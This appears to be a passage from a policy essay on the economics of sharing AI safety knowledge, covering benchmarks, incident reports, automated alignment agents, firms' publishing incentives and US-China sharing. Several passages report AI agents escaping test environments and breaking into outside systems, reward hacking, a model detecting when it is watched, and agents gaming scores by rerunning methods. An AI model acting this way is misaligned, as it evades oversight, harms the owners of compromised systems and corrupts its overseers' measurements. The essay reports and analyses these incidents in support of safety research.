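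A second benchmark for the same failure adds a lot, and so does a third. Benchmarks also need replacing, because tasks that tested one generation of models become too easy for the next. Evaluation methods are therefore better-shot goods that come close to summation. The software for running the tests is an exception, since researchers can compare results more easily if they all use the same version.

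Testing a Claude model tells us little about a DeepSeek model, so evaluation results add up model by model, which makes them a summation good. There are many models to test. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models from nine Chinese developers and found published safety test results for 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A leader could test other developers' open models at its own expense, but it cannot test a model that a rival keeps to itself. If the danger comes mostly from one bad model, testing the others gives little protection.

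Incident reports, which describe what went wrong during an AI system's development or use, are the clearest example of a summation good, one whose total supply is the sum of everyone's contributions. In 2026, for example, OpenAI, the American firm behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents had got out of a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Often only the firm concerned knows about an incident, so a leader cannot produce a report of what happened in a rival's laboratory, however much it spends.

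Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, looked for incidents in the technical papers of Chinese developers. He found agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and some that crashed internal systems, but he found no breakout from a properly secured environment. He traces the American and Chinese cases to the same cause, reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Reports from a single developer would not have shown that all these developers have this problem. Colville notes that neither China nor the United States has a general rule requiring firms to disclose such incidents publicly.

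| Kind of safety knowledge | What a second party adds | Type of good |
|---|---|---|
| The idea behind an alignment method | A check for mistakes, but otherwise little | Best-shot |
| Alignment method in working order | A version that fits a different model | Better-shot |
| Interpretability | Checks on other kinds of text and other model families | Better-shot |
| Evaluation method | Another angle on the same failure, and replacements for worn-out tests | Better-shot, close to summation |
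| Evaluation result | Facts about another model | Summation |
| Incident report | Facts that only the party involved may have | Summation |

### A discovery or a continuing service

Polio vaccines had to be invented only once, but manufacturers have to update influenza vaccines regularly because the virus changes. If developers must refit alignment methods for each generation of models, safety knowledge is more like influenza vaccines.

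This changes who will pay. In the earlier example, three states value a finding at 100, 30 and 10, and it costs 60. Suppose the benefit is spread evenly over five generations of models, so the large state gains 20 from each. If the method works on all five unchanged, the large state still gains 40 by paying for it alone. If each of the four later generations needs refitting work that costs 15, the total cost is 120. The large state would lose 20 by paying for it all, so it never starts, although the three states together would gain 20.

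A service can also stop, whereas a published discovery remains available even if its finder loses interest or falls out with its neighbours. If a leader stopped updating its methods, the others would have only the methods that worked on the last generation of models and would have to develop the next ones themselves. Many of them would be out of practice or would never have done this work.

It is hard to predict how much refitting will be needed in the future. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to be new, or to have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a test. They also expect harder failures to show up only when agents work for days at a time, which makes each experiment slow and expensive. But refitting for known failures is becoming very cheap. An agent cost them about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the chips for training.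 A developer that can refit its own models at that price hardly needs a leader to do it, provided it can get access to the agents.

### Who can produce the knowledge

Blomquist and colleagues point out that, unlike the knowledge safety research produces, its inputs (computing power, funding and specialised talent) become less available to others when one party uses them, and their owners can withhold them. The necessary expertise is also concentrated in particular institutions and regions.

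Many people can do the early stages of this work, since most of the experiments above needed only small models and a few hours of computing time, which universities can afford. The last stage, trying a method on one of the most advanced models, needs permission from the firm that owns the model. Wen and colleagues could test their method on Claude Sonnet 4 because they had access to Anthropic's production system. Small-model results are an unreliable guide to large models, so a leader has to take part in the last stage even if it did none of the earlier research.

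China has the largest body of research outside the Western firms and institutes discussed so far, and it is growing. Concordia AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of the most advanced models rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. An earlier edition of Concordia's survey, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counted nearly 15 such papers a month over the previous six months and identified 11 groups that had written a substantial portion of them. These counts don't show China's share of the world's research. They are also a loose measure of what the research adds, because ten papers that refine a known technique may matter less than one with a new idea.

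Independent research in China has very little funding, which the newsletter ChinaTalk attributes more to law than to a lack of interest. China's 2016 Charity Law places charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and another law from that year requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. In the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80 to 90% of their money abroad to raising 80 to 90% of it at home. Total charitable giving in 2023 was about $21 billion in China and $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, and found that independent safety work in China has almost no funding.

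The state therefore leads the work. The largest Chinese institutions in the field belong to the government or have its backing, and safety is only one of their tasks. Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database, but it also builds its own models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is a network of people who work at other organisations, and it has no budget or staff of its own.

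This affects how likely Chinese research is to cover ideas the leader has neglected. A ChinaTalk writer argues that people outside the state system are more likely to pursue ideas that nobody in power cares about yet. A state-run programme might still differ usefully from an American one, because Beijing's worries differ from San Francisco's. But according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Chinese authorities still focus mainly on whether content breaks state rules, and the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

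Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving Chinese firms with less computing power for testing. They have an interest in saying so, since export controls are now their main grievance with Washington. Their claim is still plausible, because testing and training use the same chips, and a firm short of chips will probably cut testing first.

### Whether AI researchers strengthen the leaders

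If AI agents can do safety research, the number of trained people in a country matters less and access to good agents matters more. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents cost $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

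Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it did. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck alone would push it up, and researchers at leading firms might have done better with more time and stronger incentives. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, which suggests that it is hard to get a method right without a trial run.

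Anthropic's summary of the study reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the human figure is an average for the six people who worked on that failure, and the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues think the study supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

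Part of the study was possible only inside a leading firm, because only a model's developer has an unfinished version to work on. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on the Petri tests, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. If each model helps to align the next one, a firm with a strong model also has a head start on the safety of its successor.

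Followers also benefit because Anthropic published the code that runs the agents, so anyone who can pay for Claude, or who has a comparable model, can use them on their own system. The agents did not need a stronger model to imitate, and 74% of their methods drew on the target model's own answers. The knowledge that needs to be found only once may be how to run the search, and that knowledge is close to a best-shot good. In that case, followers still need a good enough agent, and a firm or government can cut off access to an agent much more easily than it can withdraw a published paper.

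Running more agents does not amount to having more independent research groups. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published technique, and for power-seeking, 95% relied on one family of techniques. Wen and colleagues found that their agents converged on a few approaches unless each was assigned a different starting direction, which also led to faster progress and a higher final score. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from starting agents on human ideas, even when each of five agents had a different idea. The two studies set different problems, and neither shows whether a leader with thousands of copies of one model could replace research groups in other countries that think differently.

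The agents also depended on other people's published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey from the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the drop is real, a leader that automated its own research would still draw on the work of many others and would lose something if they stopped doing it.

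A second party could also catch mistakes. A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts for cheating, usually because the agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. None of these became a method that Chen and colleagues reported. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse possibility: automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving a developer confident in an unsafe model. The risk is greatest for problems where no benchmark can settle whether an answer is right, which Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided. A leader's own agents might share the blind spot that caused the error, so another laboratory, with different people and a different model, would have a better chance of finding it.

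Wen and colleagues think that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing the measurements that agents work towards. Universities and small institutes can do much of this design work without owning an advanced model, and a new benchmark is still useful when a leader has already published several.

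## What leading firms and national institutes share and what they keep

A new benchmark or alignment method helps other developers only if its owner shares it. The owner has already paid for the research, and writing it up costs little by comparison, so the decision to share depends mostly on how the owner's position would change if its rivals had the same knowledge.

### Reasons to give it away

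*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) examined the incentives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It says that a reputation for safety helps a firm attract talented researchers and customers, and that safety research can help a firm comply with regulation and improve its products. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. Of these incentives, only reputation depends on letting outsiders see the work, because a firm gets the other benefits even if it keeps its methods secret.

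A firm may also publish safety methods to protect itself from its competitors' mistakes. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that many researchers expect stricter and costlier rules to become politically possible only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Those rules would probably bind every developer, including the careful ones, so a firm also gains if its published method makes a careless rival less likely to cause such an incident.

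Firms also share safety work to influence standards. If regulators adopt a firm's published tests, its rivals have to adapt to a procedure that it already follows. Blomquist and colleagues expect that great powers might likewise set standards for everyone that mainly serve themselves. In June 2026 OpenAI backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting of safety incidents and of tests for catastrophic risk. A firm that already reports such things loses little when the law makes its competitors do the same.

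Max von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute's European arm, thinks many of the firms' safety concerns are sincere. But in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he warned against letting the firms form a "safety cartel". A firm that shares knowledge to gain influence will tend to release what it wants others to adopt, which may not be what they most need.

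An invented example shows when these motives are strong enough for a firm to publish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival will cause a serious accident in the next few years, and that the resulting rules would cost the firm $2 billion. Publishing a safety method would cut the chance to 9%, which is worth $20 million to the firm. If the method doesn't make models more useful and takes $2 million of staff time to write up, the firm publishes it. If it does make models more useful, and rivals who had it would win $50 million of the firm's business, the firm keeps it.

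The firm's rivals gain the $50 million it loses. Suppose six firms each hold a method like this one. If all six released their methods, the chance of an accident would fall from 10% to 4%, which would be worth $120 million to each firm. Customers would have little reason to switch, because every product would have improved. Yet each firm would do better still by keeping its own method while the others published theirs, so without some kind of agreement, none would want to go first.

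### Reasons to keep it

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a firm might not publish. Competitors or foreign governments could use research that makes models both safer and more capable, and a detailed description of a safeguard can help people defeat it. A firm may also simply not want to spend time writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability fairly safe to publish, but they think firms should hold back some work on defending models against attack.

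Firms also resist writing down exactly what they would do in a crisis because, Mengesha argues, strategic ambiguity gives them bargaining power with regulators and competitors. The leading firms publish the warning signs that would make them tighten their safeguards, but they seldom publish the reasoning they would use to decide how to respond to those signs. Other firms and governments would need that reasoning to plan a joint response.

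Lawsuits may give firms a further reason to be careful about publishing tests in which their own models behaved badly, because claimants could use the tests in court. Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, notes in an article for the Fletcher School at Tufts University that many of the people suing OpenAI allege psychological manipulation, wrongful death or assisted suicide.

The firms' publications fit these reasons only in part. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Thirty-one concerned better ways of training models on human feedback, which is also a way to make products more useful, and 19 concerned interpretability. So the firms did publish some work that competitors could use. But the count covers only published papers, so it does not show how much research the firms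 kept to themselves.

The three firms published nothing on the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another, only two papers on systems that are safe by design, and only one on building small misaligned models to study them. Delaney and colleagues expected little change in the firms' incentives to do such work, so they thought it might progress slowly unless governments, universities or charities paid for it.

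### OpenAI's pledge to provide public goods

Ebrahim recounts that OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would make its findings public and royalty-free. Its 2018 charter set a narrower aim, committing OpenAI to "providing public goods that help society navigate the path to AGI". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. At the time, the commitment meant publishing most of its research. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing later, but expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. It also promised to promote the broad adoption of safety research by other developers.

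The case for relying on leaders assumes that they can share what makes their models safe while keeping what makes them powerful. This is hard to do with research that makes models both safer and more powerful.

The firm's circumstances have changed since then. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless it restructured into a more conventional for-profit company (Fortune, 2026). It has also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Ebrahim takes this as a sign that it is putting profit before safety, though a change of wording is weak evidence by itself.

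OpenAI's newer promises are vaguer than its charter. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), the firm's chief executive, set out five principles and wrote that no laboratory can ensure a good future alone. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious alignment problems before going further. He promised to be open about any change in the firm's operating principles, but he did not repeat the charter's pledge to share safety research.

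In practice OpenAI still shares some of its safety knowledge. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in September 2026, it reported that the rate of misaligned outcomes on one test of computer use had fallen from 18.8% for an earlier model to 3.4%. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor and that the model had begun to detect when testers were watching it, as Tom's Hardware describes. These results suggest to other developers that better behaviour may come with reasoning that is harder to check. But OpenAI has kept the computer-use test internal, so they cannot run it on their own models.

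### What anyone can use

The clearest public good in the field is Inspect, an open-source toolkit released in May 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Researchers use it to build repeatable tests, score the answers and compare models. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's main toolkit, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own software, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, built its testing platform on top of Inspect. Other governments use it too. One provider paid for the toolkit and others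 could stop duplicating the work, as the best-shot account predicts.

Pepy.tech's *inspect-ai* page counts more than 115 million downloads of the toolkit, including 3.7 million in one 30-day period. These figures give only a rough idea of the number of users because they include automated downloads, which happen whenever a program reinstalls the toolkit to check a change in its own code.

The institute has also kept updating Inspect, releasing a new version on 26 September 2026, more than two years after the first (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, 2026). In June 2026 it also released its Engineering Playbook, which explains how to contain untrusted code, audit the requests researchers send to commercial models, and host very large open models. The institute says every team attempting serious evaluation tends to build this supporting infrastructure from scratch.

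Its other large contribution is money. The Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Its backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, several charitable funders, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. That is very roughly 0.1% of the $6.6 billion it raised in late 2024, though the grant is only part of its safety spending.

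In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese gave a reason for a leader to fund research it does not control. She said independent teams need to test different assumptions and approaches, because no organisation will solve the hardest problems in isolation. This argument supports treating alignment methods as better-shot goods, and it comes from a firm that might have been expected to do the research by itself. Contributing is also good for a firm's reputation, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

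The institute received more than 800 applications for the funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 across eight countries, so applicants in at least 34 countries got nothing. The awards range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

The grants also went well beyond what the firms had published. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received one to develop a system that is safe by design, one of the gaps Delaney and colleagues had found. The system pairs a component that proposes hypotheses with another that checks them. The developers want the two to communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. They train the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible. In another project, economists at Yale and MIT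 are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Physicists and computer scientists at Stanford are looking for a training procedure with more predictable results.

Projects under the fund may take 6 to 24 months, so most of the findings are still to come, and some may not be public goods. The institute also offers grant holders private investment to develop commercial alignment products, according to its page on *The Alignment Project*, and firms can withhold such products from anyone who does not pay.

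A separate Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offers researchers worldwide smaller grants of £50,000 to £200,000 a project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* tells applicants to propose research that would not happen without the money. This condition matters in the economics of public goods because a grant adds nothing if it pays for work that a leader or a university would have done anyway.

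Anthropic mainly contributes tools, including the Petri testing program and the code that runs its automated researchers. This software is a public good that anyone can download, but it only works with a capable model, which is usually a paid service.

Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so people elsewhere can run, study and modify the models on their own machines. But Chinese developers publish few safety results, as the SemiAnalysis count showed. OpenAI and Anthropic publish test results for models whose weights they keep private.

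Open weights help researchers who study how safeguards work, but they also help people who want to remove those safeguards. Volunteers already distribute modified models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she thinks the harm from these models outweighs their benefit to security research. ByteDance has set up a dedicated alignment team and is hiring researchers for it, so Chinese firms may publish more safety work in the future.

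### What the firms share among themselves

In the example of the six firms, an exchange solves the problem of going first, because each firm releases its method only if the others do the same. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, gives the leading American firms a place to arrange such exchanges. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members in late 2025 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese or European developer was a member, and neither was Elon Musk's xAI.

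In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement for its members to share safety information with one another voluntarily. Felstead found very few public details of how it works, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members exchange. The shared information is clearly a club good. The Forum's AI Safety Fund is closer to a public good, since it pays independent researchers.

A club of this kind reduces the risk of an accident at a member firm but does nothing directly for firms outside it. If the next serious accident happens at an outside firm, the members may face the same new rules as everybody else. Whether it makes sense to leave a firm out therefore depends on how much damage it could do, as well as how much it competes with the members.

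In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal evaluations on the other's publicly released models and published the findings, so outsiders could read the results without belonging to the arrangement. But the exercise was limited, because other researchers can also test released models, though without the firms' internal tests. Felstead regards the restriction to released models as a shortcoming. If the firms had tested each other's models before release, they might have found problems in time to fix them, but each would have had to show a competitor its unfinished product.

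American competition law makes all this harder. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some outright, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, and judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They would normally apply this weighing to an exchange of alignment methods. But they might treat an agreement to pause development whenever one firm's model failed a safety test as a limit on output, and condemn it outright.

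Felstead argues that the possibility of a competition case can deter firms from cooperating, even if they would probably win. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) had already recommended that developers pool their work on safety research, shared benchmarks and datasets, provided they stayed within competition law and did not endanger their own security.

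Competition law mainly concerns agreements between competitors, and a firm that publishes a method on its own initiative makes no such agreement. This is a reason for firms to publish rather than exchange methods privately. But a firm that is unwilling to publish and nervous about exchanging may keep the method to itself.

### What only chosen partners get

A model that finds software flaws well can help people repair them or exploit them. In 2026 the leading firms therefore restricted who could use their strongest models for this purpose. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI sold Astra more widely but limited its full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

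Restricting access is a safety measure here, because attackers could use the model too if everyone had access. A restricted model can still produce a public good. If a partner uses it to find a flaw in a widely used program and releases a fix, everyone who runs that program is safer, including people in countries with no access to the model. Altman wrote in April that developers need to use such models quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

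Outsiders benefit only if the partners choose to examine software they use. A government that depends on a locally written tax system gets nothing unless somebody with access looks at that system. The time to fix flaws is also limited. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated in September 2026 that the best models with open weights were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If the gap is the same for cybersecurity skills, partners have about four months to make repairs before anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws.

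A leader's models can also harm countries that have no say in how the leader uses them. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's models escaped their testing restrictions in July 2026 and compromised computer systems controlled by the Australian and Canadian governments. Public bodies in both countries back the Alignment Project.

The choice of partners also has commercial consequences. A software company with early access can repair its products before a rival without access can, and sell them as the safer option. Von Thun's warning about a cartel was about who writes safety rules, but it applies equally to a firm that decides which of its customers' competitors can defend themselves. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American firms have both real safety concerns and commercial worries about cheaper Chinese models. Either motive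 would lead a firm to exclude the same companies.

### How much of the supply is public

| What leaders supply | Who can use it directly | What everyone else gets | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and its evaluations | Anyone | The same | Public |
| Alignment Project grants | 60 projects in eight countries | Whatever the grant holders publish | Mostly public |
| Anthropic's auditing tools and agent code | Anyone with access to a capable model | The code | Public, but needs a club good to run |
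| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models | The two firms | The published findings | Club, with public results |
| Frontier Model Forum's information exchange | Its members | Very little | Club |
| Strongest cybersecurity models | Partners the firms choose | Repairs to shared software | Club |

Half of the items in the table are public or mostly public. The full supply is probably less open, because outsiders seldom hear about private exchanges. The public share also looks smaller when judged by what a developer of an advanced model would need. The public supply is strongest in ideas, testing software and benchmarks, which many people could have produced. Leading firms and institutes keep more of what only they can produce, such as tests of unreleased models, private accounts of what went wrong, and details of how they fit a safety method to a commercial model. These details matter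 most when a method that worked on small models fails on a commercial one, as Wen and colleagues' method did.

There are exceptions. OpenAI published an account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported the failed test on its own model. But an incident with an outside victim is hard to keep secret, and a firm has less reason to report one that stayed inside its own systems.

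Firms also publish safety frameworks, which state the dangers they will test for and what they will do about them. Twelve leading companies published or updated theirs in 2025. A competitor can learn from a framework what another firm worries about, but it still has to build its own tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes an "evidential inversion" in the field. In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure when a claim has larger consequences, but for the most advanced models, such claims often come with less.

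The public supply of safety knowledge also depends on decisions that providers can reverse. In February 2026, the UK government announced the first Alignment Project grants and promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications and now thinks it unlikely that it will run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Firms can also change their research priorities. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) describes a shift at Google DeepMind from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to more practical interpretability work, while Anthropic continued to pursue ambitious reverse-engineering.

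Users can rely more on what a provider has already released than on what it might release next. If the British government stopped funding Inspect, users could keep the code and maintain it themselves, because the licence allows them to. A firm's chosen partners have no such protection, since the firm can end their access at any time.

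## Whether a leader will share safety methods with a rival state

A firm deciding whether to publish a safety method weighs the accidents the method might prevent against the business it might lose. A government deciding whether to share a method with a rival state faces a similar choice. It could lose more than a firm would, because the method might strengthen the rival's armed forces and spies as well as its products. It could also gain more, because a serious AI accident abroad might harm its own population.

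### When sharing pays

Let Δp be the amount by which a method would lower the chance of a serious accident in the rival state. Let H be the harm such an accident would do to the leader, and L the leader's loss from any capability that the method passes on. If the leader considers only its own interests, it shares when

Δp × H > L.

Suppose an accident would do the leader 1,000 units of harm, and sharing a safety method would cut the chance of an accident from 6% to 4%. Sharing would then reduce the leader's expected harm by 20 units (0.02 × 1,000). If the capability it passes on would harm it by 15 units, the leader shares and gains 5 overall. If that harm would be 40 units, it refuses, even though the method already exists and copying it would take almost no resources.

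Refusing to share can be sensible for the leader even when it is bad for the world. Suppose the accident would also do 3,000 units of harm to other countries, including the rival. Sharing is then worth 80 units to the world, twice what the leader would lose by sharing. The same gap between private and shared benefit makes a lone provider stop its research too early.

The leader has to guess all three numbers. How much sharing lowers the chance of an accident depends partly on whether the rival trusts a method from its adversary and whether feeling safer makes it race faster. If there is only an even chance that the rival would use the method properly, the expected benefit of sharing halves to 10, so a loss of 15 is enough to prevent it. The loss doesn't halve, because the rival can still gain the capability without using the method for safety.

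The rival can make sharing worthwhile by offering something in return. A leader that would lose 40 and gain 20 by sharing will do so if the rival offers something worth more than 20, such as a safety method, a frank account of an accident or a trade concession. If two states exchange methods that pass on equal amounts of capability, neither gains on the other and most of the loss disappears. But a leader that is well ahead gets less than it gives. If the rival's best method is worth only 10 to the leader, its total gain of 30 is still less than its loss of 40.

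Former American officials argued in July 2026 that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Beijing would learn about American work in the same way, so the leader has to weigh what it would learn against what it would reveal.

One objection to secrecy is that a capable rival will find the method anyway. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most of the same technical secrets sooner or later, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up.

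If the rival would eventually find the method by itself, the case for secrecy is weaker, but so is the case for sharing. Suppose that the gain of 20 and the loss of 15 are both spread evenly over five years, and that the rival would find the method after one year. The leader then gains 4 and loses 3 by sharing, so it still shares. If the total loss were 40, it would gain 4 and lose 8, so it would still refuse. The answer changes mainly when the rival would acquire the method's capability benefits sooner than its safety benefits. That is plausible, since developers everywhere search hard for capabilities they can sell. In that case, sharing gives the rival little capability that it would not soon have had, and still prevents accidents.

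### Safety methods that also make models more capable

The leader's loss from sharing a safety method depends heavily on the safety-capability overlap, the degree to which the method also makes a model more capable. If the leader would lose 80 by giving away a pure capability method, it would lose 8 by sharing a safety method with a 10% overlap and 40 by sharing one with a 50% overlap. Since sharing is worth 20 in the example, the leader would share methods with an overlap below 25% and keep the rest.

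A government would have to judge case by case whether a safety method could also serve a rival's aims, because the overlap arises in several ways. Some methods serve both purposes directly. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it respect freedom and equality, but RAND points out that the same technique can make it follow Chinese Communist Party ideology.

Other methods are easy to repurpose. A test of whether a model can help attack computer systems can also be used to train the model to do so. A government that shared such a test so that a rival could check its own models would also be giving the rival training material.

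Safety research can also lead to unintended capability gains. In a few cases, discoveries in interpretability have inspired new model designs that need less computing power. RAND notes that these designs are no safer, and that they help developers with few resources, including Chinese firms that cannot buy the best American chips. So a leader that restricts its rival's access to chips has an extra reason to withhold research that might make up for the shortage.

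This is in tension with Delaney and colleagues' view that interpretability is fairly safe to publish. Both judgements could be right on average, since most findings probably lead to no new design, but a cautious government can't easily tell in advance which ones will.

A safety method can strengthen a rival without changing a model's test scores. An army will not give much responsibility to a system it can't control, so a method that makes the system more obedient may also make it more useful in war. RAND compares such methods to "seatbelts and brakes", which can encourage people to drive faster.

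Work on checking claims about AI systems seems the easiest to separate from work on capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model. A method for doing this probably does nothing to improve anyone's model.

How an inspector phrases a question also affects how much the answer reveals. An inspector who asks what data a developer used to train a model may learn something valuable, while one who asks only whether the developer used a particular dataset the inspector already has gets a yes or a no. The 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, similarly limits what they learn by allowing only certified sensors with a resolution the parties agreed beforehand.

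Even here the separation is incomplete, because formal verification could reveal properties of a system that its own developers did not know about. Those findings could be used to improve the system, and the rival might benefit more than the leader.

### Nuclear locks

States have long had to decide whether to share nuclear weapons safety methods with rivals. Two kinds of device are particularly relevant. A permissive action link is an electro-mechanical lock that prevents people from using a weapon without a code. An environmental sensing device helps prevent accidental explosions by distinguishing a weapon's normal flight from an abnormal event, such as a fall from a truck.

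It seems obvious that experienced nuclear states should share weapon locks with every nuclear-armed state, because a government that sees an accidental explosion may mistake it for an attack and retaliate. Harold Agnew, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, thought any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get help with the locks, and his examples included China and Iran.

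But the United States has been selective. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) tries to explain why, using archives and interviews with senior participants. The table shows his four cases.

| Country | Years | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
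| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

Ding argues that how feasible it is to help depends on the features of the technology. American experts could explain the early locks in outline because, as Bucknall and colleagues put it, the locks were simple enough to describe without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. More complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing a job and can't fully write down. Scientists pass it on by working together, which risks revealing secrets. Ding concludes that they first need sustained technical cooperation to build enough trust to share the know-how without the secrets.

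Under the sharing condition, a leader may refuse to share a safety method because the device is complex. Suppose a written description of a complex device would lower the chance of an accident by only half a percentage point, because the recipient could not build the device properly from it. That reduction is worth 5 to the leader. If the secrets it would give away are worth 8 to it, the leader refuses to share.

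Joint work might achieve the full 2 points, worth 20. But if the scientists barely know each other and can't be sure what is safe to discuss, the loss might be 30, so the leader refuses that too. After years of contact the loss might fall to 12, and joint work becomes worthwhile. Only the technology and the scientists' relationship have changed, not the rival's intentions or the danger of an accident.

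Earlier explanations focused on the motives of the country giving the help. A government may lose support at home or among its allies for helping an enemy. It may also worry about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, because giving safety devices to a new nuclear state might look like approval and encourage others to follow. The recipient might also take greater risks once it had the devices. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that locks on nuclear weapons would lead Pakistan to keep its arsenal at a higher state of readiness, which could increase the danger overall.

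Political cost doesn't explain the Soviet case well. The United States shared the locks with the Soviet Union in the years of the Cuban missile crisis, yet thirty years later it refused more advanced help to China, with which it had full diplomatic relations. Fear of encouraging new nuclear states fits Pakistan, which tested its first weapons in 1998, much better than China, which had tested one in 1964. Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but four is a small number and the United States was the donor in each. Trust between scientists and goodwill between governments are also hard to separate in the Russian case, because Russia was politically easier to help in the 1990s than before. A case in which Washington refused to share a simple device for political reasons would count against Ding's explanation, but none of the four cases involves such a refusal.

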